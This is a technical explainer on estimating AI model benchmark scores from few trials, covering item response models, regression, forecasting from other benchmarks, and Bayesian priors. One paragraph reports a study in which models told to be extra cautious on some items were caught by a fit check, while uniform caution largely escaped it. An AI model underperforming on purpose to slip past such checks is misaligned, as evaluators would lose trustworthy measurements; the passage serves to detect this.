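An item response model uses only whether each answer was right. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) also uses the content of the answers. Its method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures how differently each pair of models answered the same items. It uses these differences to place all the models in an eight-dimensional space, where models that answer similarly are close together. A linear regression fitted to the earlier models' positions and full scores then predicts the new model's full score from its position. The new model's answers don't need grading, which helps when grading is expensive.

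The researchers tested this on four tasks with results from 93 to 95 models. They left out every model from the new model's family and drew 1,024 random sets of items. The table gives average errors in percentage points with 16 and 64 items. The combined method uses similarity, ability from a one-parameter item response model, and a small weight on the plain score.

| Task | Average of earlier models, no trials | Plain score | Item response model | Similarity | Combined |
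|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9.3 | 9.6 / 4.8 | 8.0 / 3.9 | 5.1 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.1 |
| Medicine | 13.1 | 8.7 / 4.3 | 7.3 / 3.6 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 6.1 / 3.2 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 / 2.0 | 13.3 / 12.8 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 3.1 | 8.2 / 7.0 | 6.8 / 4.2 |

In law, a plain score from 16 trials was a slightly worse estimate than the average score of the earlier models, which required no new trials. A small sample is most useful when combined with earlier results.

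On tasks other than translation, the item response model reduced the error of the plain score by 16% to 21%. The items were chosen at random, so this gain came entirely from accounting for their difficulty. It is close to the 22% reduction in the worked example (from 9.1 to 7.1 points). The model did badly in translation, probably because translations receive graded scores and this version assumes a pass or a fail. Similarity did poorly in mathematics, where the item response model had the lowest error at both sample sizes. No method was best on every task, but the combined method was best or nearly best in 14 of 16 settings, which also included samples of one and four items.

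Similarity methods need enough earlier models. When Helm and colleagues used only 20, chosen at random, the median error in law was 8.8 points. The middle half of the errors ran from 5.4 to 13.4 points, and the worst was 40. An expensive agent test may have fewer than 20 earlier models.

### The case for ordinary regression

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, argue that evaluators don't need the notions of ability and difficulty at all. They treat each item as a possible predictor of the full score. The evaluator picks a few good predictors and fits a regression on the earlier models:

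predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the model solved that item and 0 if not. There are more items than earlier models, so many sets of weights would fit perfectly. The method, ridge regression, therefore penalises large weights. The best version also includes products of pairs of x values, because solving two particular items may mean more than solving each one separately.

The method first chooses the item most closely related to the full score. It then keeps adding items that are strongly related to the score but overlap little with those already chosen. Two items that the same models solve are partly redundant, even if each predicts the score well.

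The researchers tested this on a public leaderboard with 448 models and seven benchmarks. They used 30 earlier models, selected to cover the range of scores, and ran 10% of each benchmark's items on the rest. They then repeated the test on six of the benchmarks with new models from a family that was missing from the earlier models. The typical errors, in points, were:

| Method | Models like the earlier ones | New family |
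|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected items | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 2.35 | 2.61 |
| Plain score on random items | 3.54 | 3.34 |

For models like the earlier ones, random sampling would need about 27% of the items to match the regression and about 20% to match the item response method. The regression also ranked more pairs of models correctly. Applying the same kind of regression to items selected by older methods improved those methods' predictions, so part of the benefit comes from how the evaluator uses the answers.

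This is good evidence that a simple method can match or beat an elaborate one when the new model resembles the earlier ones. But the result depends on the amount of data. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that with only 15 earlier models, the item response method was better for keeping error low, because it picks a broad range of items instead of relying on weak evidence about which are most informative. A 10% sample of a 100-task agent test would also contain only ten items, fewer than most of these experiments used.

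### Why the standard error of θ is too small

The formula 1/√(total information) treats a and b as known, but they are estimates, and selecting the most informative items favours those whose discrimination the fit has overestimated. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and refitted those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

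Information depends on the square of the discrimination, a², so even the improved fit can overstate precision. If the true discrimination is 68% of the fitted value, the items carry 46% of the expected information, and a reported standard error of 0.37 should be about 0.54. If the true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value, the standard error should be about 1.3.

Analysts can test for this problem in advance by simulating results from known values of a and b, with as many models and items as in the real table, and checking whether the fit recovers those values. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations with few models and many items as a reason for such checks.

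A single θ can also combine several abilities. Suppose half a benchmark tests coding and half tests mathematics, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.8 among earlier models. If the most discriminating items are all coding problems, an adaptive test will measure coding ability very precisely. But even if we knew a model's coding ability perfectly, our estimate of its mathematical ability would still have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. With an average slope of 0.15, this produces an error of 9 points on the mathematics half and 4.5 points on the whole score. More coding problems would shrink the standard error of θ towards zero without reducing this error.

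This problem arises in practice on the safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities between models, while three explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the score for harmless requests before averaging the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any method of choosing items. Evaluators should therefore estimate distinct abilities separately, or at least spread the items over all of them.

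The pattern of answers can show that an item response model doesn't fit a particular test-taker, for example when the test-taker fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed AI models to be extra cautious on only some items, and such a check flagged 80% to 100% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When the instruction applied to every item, the check flagged only 35% of runs, because the answers looked like those of a consistently more cautious model. These checks used 196 items, and repeating them with 100 gave similar results, but a test of 10 or 20 items would provide much less evidence of an unusual pattern.

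An evaluator can get a more realistic error bar by predicting the scores of earlier models whose full scores are already known. The evaluator leaves out one model family at a time, repeats the fitting and item selection without it, and records the prediction errors for that family. These errors include the effects of poorly estimated item parameters and of items that measure different abilities. They apply to a new model only if it resembles the earlier ones, and Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that their regression did worse than plain random sampling on much stronger models. An evaluator who suspects that a new model differs from the earlier ones can reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen items and use them to correct the prediction and keep its interval valid.

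## Forecasting a frontier score from smaller models and other tests

The methods described so far all need at least a few trials of the new model on the target test. An evaluator can also forecast the score before paying for any trials, using the model's training compute, its scores on cheaper tests, or an index that combines many tests into one measure of capability. These forecasts are often close on average, but they can be badly wrong for a single new frontier model.

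### Training compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model improves as its developer uses more computation to train it. Developers fit scaling laws to small, cheap models and extrapolate to larger ones. A common kind first predicts the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from the amount of computation, then converts the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve. The developer has to fit both steps again for each test and each type of model.

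In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing public models and so don't require training a series of small ones. The method condenses each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability measures, then fits a formula that predicts the score on a harder test from those measures.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combine scaling laws with the item response model. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

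θ = c + m × log(compute).

With c and m fitted to small models, the line gives a larger model's ability. The item response model then converts that ability into a predicted score, as before.

Truong and colleagues wanted to predict which of 25 mixtures of training data would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used 6,612 saved versions of models trained on these mixtures, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They estimated the item parameters from five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated abilities from 50 questions on each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, extrapolated from the smaller models, and counted how many pairs of mixtures they had put in the right order. Their method did better than the two-step methods on four benchmarks and about as well as the best of them on three. It found no usable trend on the other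 three, where the questions are so alike that they carry little information about ability.

This is weak support for forecasting a frontier model's score. The extrapolation stops at 1 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion. Ordering pairs is also easier than predicting scores, because forecasts that are all ten points too low can still be in the right order. Truong and colleagues also point out that the method works only for established tests, because it needs item difficulties from earlier models.

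Compute only partly predicts a model's score, because training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold per year, with estimates ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. A line relating compute to score that is fitted to last year's models will therefore tend to underestimate this year's scores.

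### Scores on other tests

Outside evaluators rarely know how much compute went into a frontier model, but they can often find its scores on other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks for a forecasting tool called BenchPress. They found parameter counts for only 25 of the models. The scores cover 2,604 of the 11,172 possible pairs of model and benchmark, or 23%, and BenchPress forecasts the rest.

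It assumes that the table has low rank, which means that a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark are enough to reproduce it approximately. BenchPress first stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where scores bunch together, and puts all benchmarks in the same units. It then predicts each cell as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The u values describe the model's particular strengths, and the v values describe how much those strengths raise its score on the benchmark. Two models with the same offset can therefore get different forecasts on a coding test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two products because adding more made their predictions of hidden scores worse. The main pattern in the completed table was general capability, and a weaker one separated coding and long documents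 from competition mathematics and web research.

In repeated tests, a random part of each model's scores was hidden, and the tool predicted it from everything else. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for a forecast that used only each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. But the tool's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, the same width that 37 random trials would give at a score of 50%.

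Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores differ widely, where few models have a score, or where no other benchmark gives closely matching results. They were also larger for weak models, for models that answer without a reasoning trace, and for models with few known scores or no similar model in the table. Removing other models from the same developer made no clear difference. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used signs like these, along with the disagreement between several prediction methods, to pick out the safest fifth of the predictions, which had a median error of 1.8 points. Predictions for an expensive new agent test that few models have attempted are unlikely to be in that fifth.

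A close match between two benchmarks can also be a coincidence. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99 in the table, but only five models have scores on both. With five models, unrelated scores correlate more strongly than 0.95 about 1% of the time, so a search through more than a hundred benchmarks will probably turn up at least one such match by chance.

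### Hidden scores and new models

Testing a forecaster on randomly hidden scores overstates how well it would predict the scores of a new frontier model. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of GPT-5's scores, the table still contained the rest, along with scores from later models, which helped show how hard each benchmark is for a model of that strength. On the day a new frontier model comes out, the forecaster has neither, so it must extrapolate beyond the strongest earlier model instead of interpolating between known models.

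In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos forecast the scores of 27 models released between January and November 2025, each time using only models that were already out. When they knew one of the new model's scores, the median error for a typical model was 9.2 points. The error fell to 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten.

The improvement is partly an artefact, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten are known, ten of the errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors, typically 0.5 points. The zeros matter less for models with many scores. For the three models with more than 60, the median errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points, which are more realistic than 2.6.

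BenchPress also predicted the newest third of the models more accurately when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think observational scaling laws are better suited than their own method to predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, which is often the task with a new frontier model.

### One scale for many tests

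The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, applies the item response idea to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)).

The model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the slope α correspond to θ, b and a for single items. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

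GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2.4 and α = 4, its predicted score would be σ(1), or 73%. A model 0.2 units stronger would get 86%.

Forecasts are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data contain little information about where the curve will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make a forecast for a stronger model too low. A single capability value also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

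Ho and colleagues also used the scale to predict METR's time horizons, which are not among the 38 benchmarks. The fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

This gives a forecast time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. Because C is in the exponent, an error of 0.2 in a model's capability roughly doubles or halves the forecast, and the ten strongest models in the study were all within about 0.2 of one another. The published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

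### The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex almost immediately after. METR takes time to test a model, so an independent forecaster tried to estimate both models' time horizons in advance. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, kept ten that tested agent work or difficult reasoning, and refitted the capability scale. The forecaster then used a regression on eight models that METR had already measured to convert capability into a time horizon, giving more weight to the stronger models.

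The forecast used only four scores for Opus and three for Codex, and Epoch AI requires at least four before it lists a model. The developers may also have published only favourable scores. The two models had just one benchmark in common, the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Yet Opus came out far ahead in the fit, largely because of a very high score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which ranked as the hardest of the ten benchmarks. The forecaster distrusted this result and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

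Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many test scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, rose. The forecast for Codex moved slightly ahead of the one for Opus, although neither had any new test scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest forecast, at 11 hours.

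By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval, and Codex at about 5.8 hours. The forecaster's guess was 27% below METR's estimate for Opus and 42% above it for Codex. The original fit ranked the two models correctly, but adding the extra data reversed the order. One case can't establish which version of the method is better, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on a single benchmark when a new model has only three or four scores.

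### Trend error and prediction error

Epoch AI had made similar forecasts in December 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, its index fitted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.92, meaning that it accounted for 92% of the variation between models. Here are the forecasts for three models and METR's measurements as of March 2026:

| Model | Forecast | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
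| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

The model with the longest forecast horizon had the shortest measured horizon. METR's figures come from a later version of its task set, which may explain part of the gap.

R² can be high despite errors of this size because it measures them relative to the differences between all the models in the fit. Time horizons range from minutes to hours. If the models typically differ from their average by a factor of five, an R² of 0.92 still leaves a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Ho and colleagues held out a random 40% of the models in their own check and got an R² of 0.85, but this mostly tested predictions for models that fall between known ones.

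The uncertainty of the fitted line is also much smaller than the uncertainty about one new model. Suppose that a forecaster fits a line to n earlier models, whose results typically lie a distance s from it. Let x₀ be the new model's capability, x̄ the average capability of the earlier models, and S the sum of their squared distances from that average. Then

error of the trend = s√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

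error for one new model = s√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S).

The extra 1 is there because the new model will fall some distance from the line, as the earlier ones did. More data shrinks the other two terms but not this one.

As an illustration, suppose that the forecast is 8 hours and that earlier models typically lie about 25% above or below the line. They are evenly spaced in capability, and the new model lies beyond the strongest by a seventh of their range. The 95% ranges are:

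| Earlier models | Range for the trend | Range for one new model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 to 12.2 hours | 4.0 to 15.8 hours |
| 80 | 7.1 to 9.0 hours | 5.1 to 12.6 hours |

With 80 models, the range for the new model is about four times as wide as the range for the trend. Even this wider range assumes the forecaster knows the new model's capability, C, exactly. With Ho and colleagues' slope, an error of 0.1 units in C would make the forecast too high or too low by a further factor of 1.45.

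The same distinction applies to trends over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval is for the average pace, not the next model's capability, and it depends on the pace staying constant. Their projection of the September 2024 trend slightly underestimated the following year's frontier models, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models.

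Some forecasts are also hard to check. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses capability values that Anthropic calculated with the same method and some internal benchmarks. The fit had an R² above 0.99, and the forecast time horizons were 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But the longest task in METR's set at the time took people 30 hours, and very few took more than 16, so METR could not have measured horizons that long reliably. The forecasts at an 80% success rate, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were within the range that METR could test.

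The errors of past forecasts show how wide the range for a new model should be, provided that each forecast used only the data available at the time. The three forecasts from December 2025 were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, though three are too few for a reliable estimate. For a forecast of 8 hours, an error of that size in either direction gives a range of about 5 to 13 hours.

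## Updating a forecast with a few frontier trials

A forecast that may be 10 points off and a test of 20 trials are both weak evidence about a new model's score. An evaluator can combine them with Bayesian methods by using the forecast as a prior and updating it with the trial results to get a posterior. The posterior depends on how many trials' worth of evidence the evaluator thinks the forecast provides, which is hard to judge for a new frontier model.

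### What a forecast is worth in trials

The usual prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean m = a/(a + b) and variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Each new success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier trials, of which a succeeded. For a forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, setting the variance equal to s² gives

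a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

A forecast of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a Beta(13.8, 9.2) prior, which carries as much weight as 0.24/0.01 − 1 = 23 trials. At $100 each, those trials would cost $2,300. By the same calculation, the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), carries as much weight as two trials. For tests with several grades instead of pass or fail, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes and can also include earlier evidence.

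How much a forecast should count depends heavily on its assumed error. The forecasting tool BenchPress, for example, had a median error of 4.6 points. If its errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 4.6/0.674 = 6.8 points, and a forecast of 50% would count as much as about 53 trials.

That figure is too optimistic for a new frontier model, because it comes from hiding scores at random, with later models still in the table. With only earlier models and one score from the new model, the median error was 9.2 points, which makes the forecast about as informative as 12 trials. More known scores would make it more informative. A median is also a poor guide to large errors. Normally distributed errors with a median size of 4.6 points would give a 90% interval 22 points wide, but the tool's own intervals were about 27 points wide.

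### Adding 20 trials

Suppose the evaluator accepts the forecast of 60% ± 10 points, runs the new model once on each of 20 randomly drawn items, and sees 14 successes. The posterior is Beta(27.8, 15.2).

| Prior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 68% | 9.7 points | 48% to 85% |
| Forecast | 65% | 7.2 points | 50% to 78% |

With a flat prior, the evaluator would need about 40 trials to get a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so using the forecast saves roughly 20 trials.

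A forecast can be somewhat wrong and still help. The prior pulls the estimate towards the forecast, which adds bias, but it also reduces the effect of luck in the trials. If the true rate is near 60%, a prior worth 23 trials reduces the typical error of a 20-trial score as long as the forecast is within about 18 points of the truth. If the forecast is further off, the evaluator would do better to use the trial score alone.

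### When the trials contradict the forecast

Now suppose the new model succeeds on 19 of the 20 items. The posterior is Beta(32.8, 10.2), with a mean of 76% and a 95% interval from 63% to 88%. The observed score of 95% is well above this interval.

Statisticians call this prior–data conflict. Under the forecast, the chance of 19 or more successes was only 0.6%, so either something unlikely happened or the forecast was wrong. The Beta posterior can't take the second possibility into account. Its mean is

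(23 × 60% + 20 × 95%)/43 = 76%,

a weighted average in which the weights depend only on the numbers of trials, however much the two sources disagree. The interval doesn't widen either. The standard deviation is 6.4 points, less than the 7.2 points after 14 successes, when the trials and the forecast agreed.

More trials correct the error slowly. If the true rate is 95%, the estimate will still be 6.5 points too low on average after 100 trials. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 380 trials, which would cost $38,000 at $100 each. A plain score would have been free of this bias from the start.

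### Discounting old data

Medical researchers have the same problem when they borrow from past patients to make a new clinical trial smaller. The old patients may differ from the new ones, so researchers often count each of them as a fraction of a patient. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define this prior as

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^w × starting prior,

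where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 an old result counts as much as a new one, and at w = 0 it counts for nothing. For a Beta prior, the evaluator simply multiplies a and b by w. At w = 0.25, the forecast becomes Beta(3.45, 2.3), worth about six trials. Here is how the weight changes the estimate after 19 successes in 20:

| Weight | Forecast worth | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the true rate exceeds 80% |
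|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 trials | 76% | 63% to 88% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 trials | 82% | 67% to 93% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 5.75 trials | 87% | 72% to 97% | 86% |
| 0 | nothing | 95% | 82% to 99.9% | 99% |

The estimate ranges from 76% to 95%, even though every row uses the same trials. The starting prior also affects the estimate. The table uses an empty prior, close to the Beta(0.01, 0.01) in *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* uses a flat starting prior. With that prior, the mean in the table would be 85% at a weight of 0.25 and 91% at a weight of 0.

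In Ibrahim and Chen's own example, the finding about a drug depended on the weight given to earlier data. They analysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 patients and borrowed from an earlier trial with 823. They gave the weight a prior and updated it with the data. When the weight averaged 0.02, equivalent to 16 earlier patients, the estimated effect was −0.12, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.57 (negative values favour the drug). At 0.26, or about 210 earlier patients, the interval still included zero. It barely excluded zero at 0.53, or about 440 earlier patients, when it ran from −0.72 to −0.01.

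The weight estimated from the data still depended on the choice of prior. Three priors with the same average, 0.5, but different spreads led to final weights of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with several priors, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give it a lot.

### Robust mixture priors

A power prior discounts the forecast by the same amount whether or not the trials agree with it. A robust mixture prior reacts to the results. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed adding a weak, spread-out component to the prior from past trials:

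prior = (1 − v) × forecast prior + v × neutral prior.

Here v is the probability, judged in advance, that the earlier results are irrelevant to the new case. After the trials, each component gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted them:

new v = vN/(vN + (1 − v)F),

where N and F are the probabilities that the neutral prior and the forecast prior gave to the observed number of successes.

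Suppose that v is 20% and the neutral prior is flat, so that every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely and N is 1/21, or 4.8%. The forecast gave exactly 14 successes a probability of 11.3%, so after 14 successes v falls to about 10% and the estimate is 65%, the same as with the forecast alone. The forecast gave 19 successes a probability of only 0.5%, so after 19 successes v rises to 70% and the estimate is 86%.

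The drawback is a wide interval when the two sources disagree. After 19 successes, it runs from 67% to 99%, wider than the 76% to 99% from a flat prior, because the evaluator has ruled out neither source. This wide interval describes the evidence more fairly than the narrow one from the plain Beta prior.

The evaluator still has to use judgement to choose v. After 19 successes, a v of 5% gives an estimate of 81% and a v of 50% gives 89%, a narrower range than the power prior's. Drug regulators have not settled on one method. According to *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance describes power priors, mixture priors and several others.

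### Estimating the discount from earlier results

Differences between the results of several earlier groups show how much to discount them. A hierarchical model assumes that each group has its own true success rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It pulls the groups' estimates close together if the groups are similar, and leaves each estimate near the group's own score if they differ widely. The groups can be AI models, topics within a test, or single items, as in optstop.

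*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a drug for a spinal disease that borrowed placebo data from earlier trials in this way. Eight earlier trials had given a placebo to 513 patients, of whom 127 improved. The share that improved varied from 12% to 37% between trials. The researchers summarised these results as Beta(11, 32), a prior with only as much weight as data from 43 patients. That was still enough to run the new trial with 24 patients on the drug and six on the placebo.

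So each past patient counted about one-twelfth as much as a new one. More patients in the same eight trials would hardly have helped, because the main uncertainty was how far a ninth trial might differ from the others. Similarly, an evaluator who runs 10,000 trials of one AI model learns almost nothing about how much its successor will differ. Developers also design each new model to be better than the last, whereas there is no reason to expect placebo groups to improve from one trial to the next. An evaluator should therefore measure how far earlier models' results were from their forecasts, not from the models' average.

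The spread is hard to estimate from a handful of groups. Weber and colleagues warn that the prior for the spread becomes crucial with fewer than five past trials, and an evaluator may well have fewer than five comparable frontier models.

### Borrowing between topics

An evaluator can also use the new model's results on other topics to help estimate its accuracy on one topic. This does not require the new model to resemble earlier ones. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* to estimate the accuracy of small language models of the time on each topic in a test, even topics with only ten questions.

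Their method first predicts the score on each topic with a regression, then combines the prediction with the observed score:

estimate = prediction + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (observed score − prediction).

σ² is the sampling variance of the observed score. τ² is the variance of the topics' true scores around the predictions. To estimate it, the researchers average the squared gaps between observed and predicted scores, then subtract the part that sampling alone would cause.

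Suppose a model solves eight of ten questions on a topic for which the regression predicts 60%. The sampling variance σ² is 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016. The updated estimate is 63% if true scores typically lie 5 points from the predictions, 68% if they typically lie 10 points away, and 74% if they typically lie 20 points away.

Fogliato and colleagues drew repeated samples from multiple-choice tests and compared the estimates with the scores on all the questions. On average, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 30% lower than the plain score and 20% lower than the regression. For topics of equal size, the median results were:

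| Questions per topic | Error of regression relative to plain score | Error of combined estimate relative to plain score | Questions a plain score would need to match the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 24 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 58 |

The last column divides the number of questions by the relative error. Borrowing was worth only two extra questions with a sample of ten, and eight with a sample of 50. The regression alone got worse relative to the plain score as the sample grew, because its bias did not shrink. On one set of text-generation tasks with large topics, even the combined estimate had a mean squared error 60% higher than the plain score's.

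The regression used the content of the questions, the model's identity and its stated confidence. Removing the content made little difference, so in practice the method mostly pulled each topic's estimate towards the model's general level.

The combined intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, and most had coverage of at least 90%, against a target of 95%. But the method is designed to give the right coverage only on average over all topics. With 20 topics, average coverage could be 95% even if the interval for one unusual topic never contained the true score. If that topic is a dangerous skill at which the model is far better than it is at the other topics, the method will pull the estimate down where accuracy matters most. Fogliato and colleagues advise against minimising average error when only some groups are of interest.

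More recently, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains on the same problem in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. They used cheap grades from other AI models to make estimates between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient. This saves expert grading, but the model being tested still has to answer every item, so it does not help when the trials are the main expense.

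### HiBayES

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute created a software package for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 results each. Their three examples show how the method works, but all three use far more data than that.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The Bayesian estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals agree with these to within about a point, as they should with so much data. The paper describes the conventional error bars as much narrower, but those bars show one standard error, not a 95% interval.

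The overall scores did differ. Averaging all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance, but the two figures measure different things, since the plain average weights items equally and the hierarchical score weights domains equally. The hierarchical interval for the overall score spans both domains, because results from two domains are little evidence of how the AI model would do in a third.

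The third example had the most complex data. It used 11,650 results from four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, at various levels of reasoning effort, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics test and an agent test. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but o1 showed no clear benefit on the hardest tasks.

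With few trials, the hierarchical model's estimates depend heavily on its priors. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% probability on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 5 points for scores near 50%. The two domains were 37 points apart, and thousands of items easily overrode the prior, but 20 items per domain would not have been enough. If the spread were 0.1, the common average would count as much as about 400 trials in each domain's estimate, and the domain's own 20 results would get about 5% of the weight. The paper describes its priors as mildly informative, but this one would be very strong in a small test.

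An evaluator should also be careful with the paper's rule that two models are equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose model A solves 300 of 500 items and model B solves 6 of 10. With flat priors, A's interval is 56% to 64% and B's is 31% to 83%. The rule calls the models equivalent, although B could be 20 points better or worse. A small sample makes this mistake more likely because it widens that model's interval.

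*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested the package with less data. Hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps an estimate steady even when the prior is wrong.

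### When the prior decides a safety finding

Critics of Bayesian methods object that a prior is subjective. The objection is especially serious when the result determines whether a developer may release a model. Suppose a developer's experience with earlier models suggests that harmful failures are rare, so it uses the prior Beta(1, 199), equivalent to 200 trials with one failure. This prior gives a 95% probability that the new model's failure rate is below 1.5% before any testing. After 20 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.4%. With a flat prior, the same 20 trials give a bound of 13%. Reporting only the 1.4% bound would present the developer's trust in its earlier models as a test result.

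Giving the prior too much weight can also lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model's success rate on a hazardous task is probably above 80%. After 19 successes in 20 trials, the probability that the rate exceeds 80% is 30% with the full forecast and 86% with a quarter of its weight, so the choice of weight determines whether the safeguards apply.

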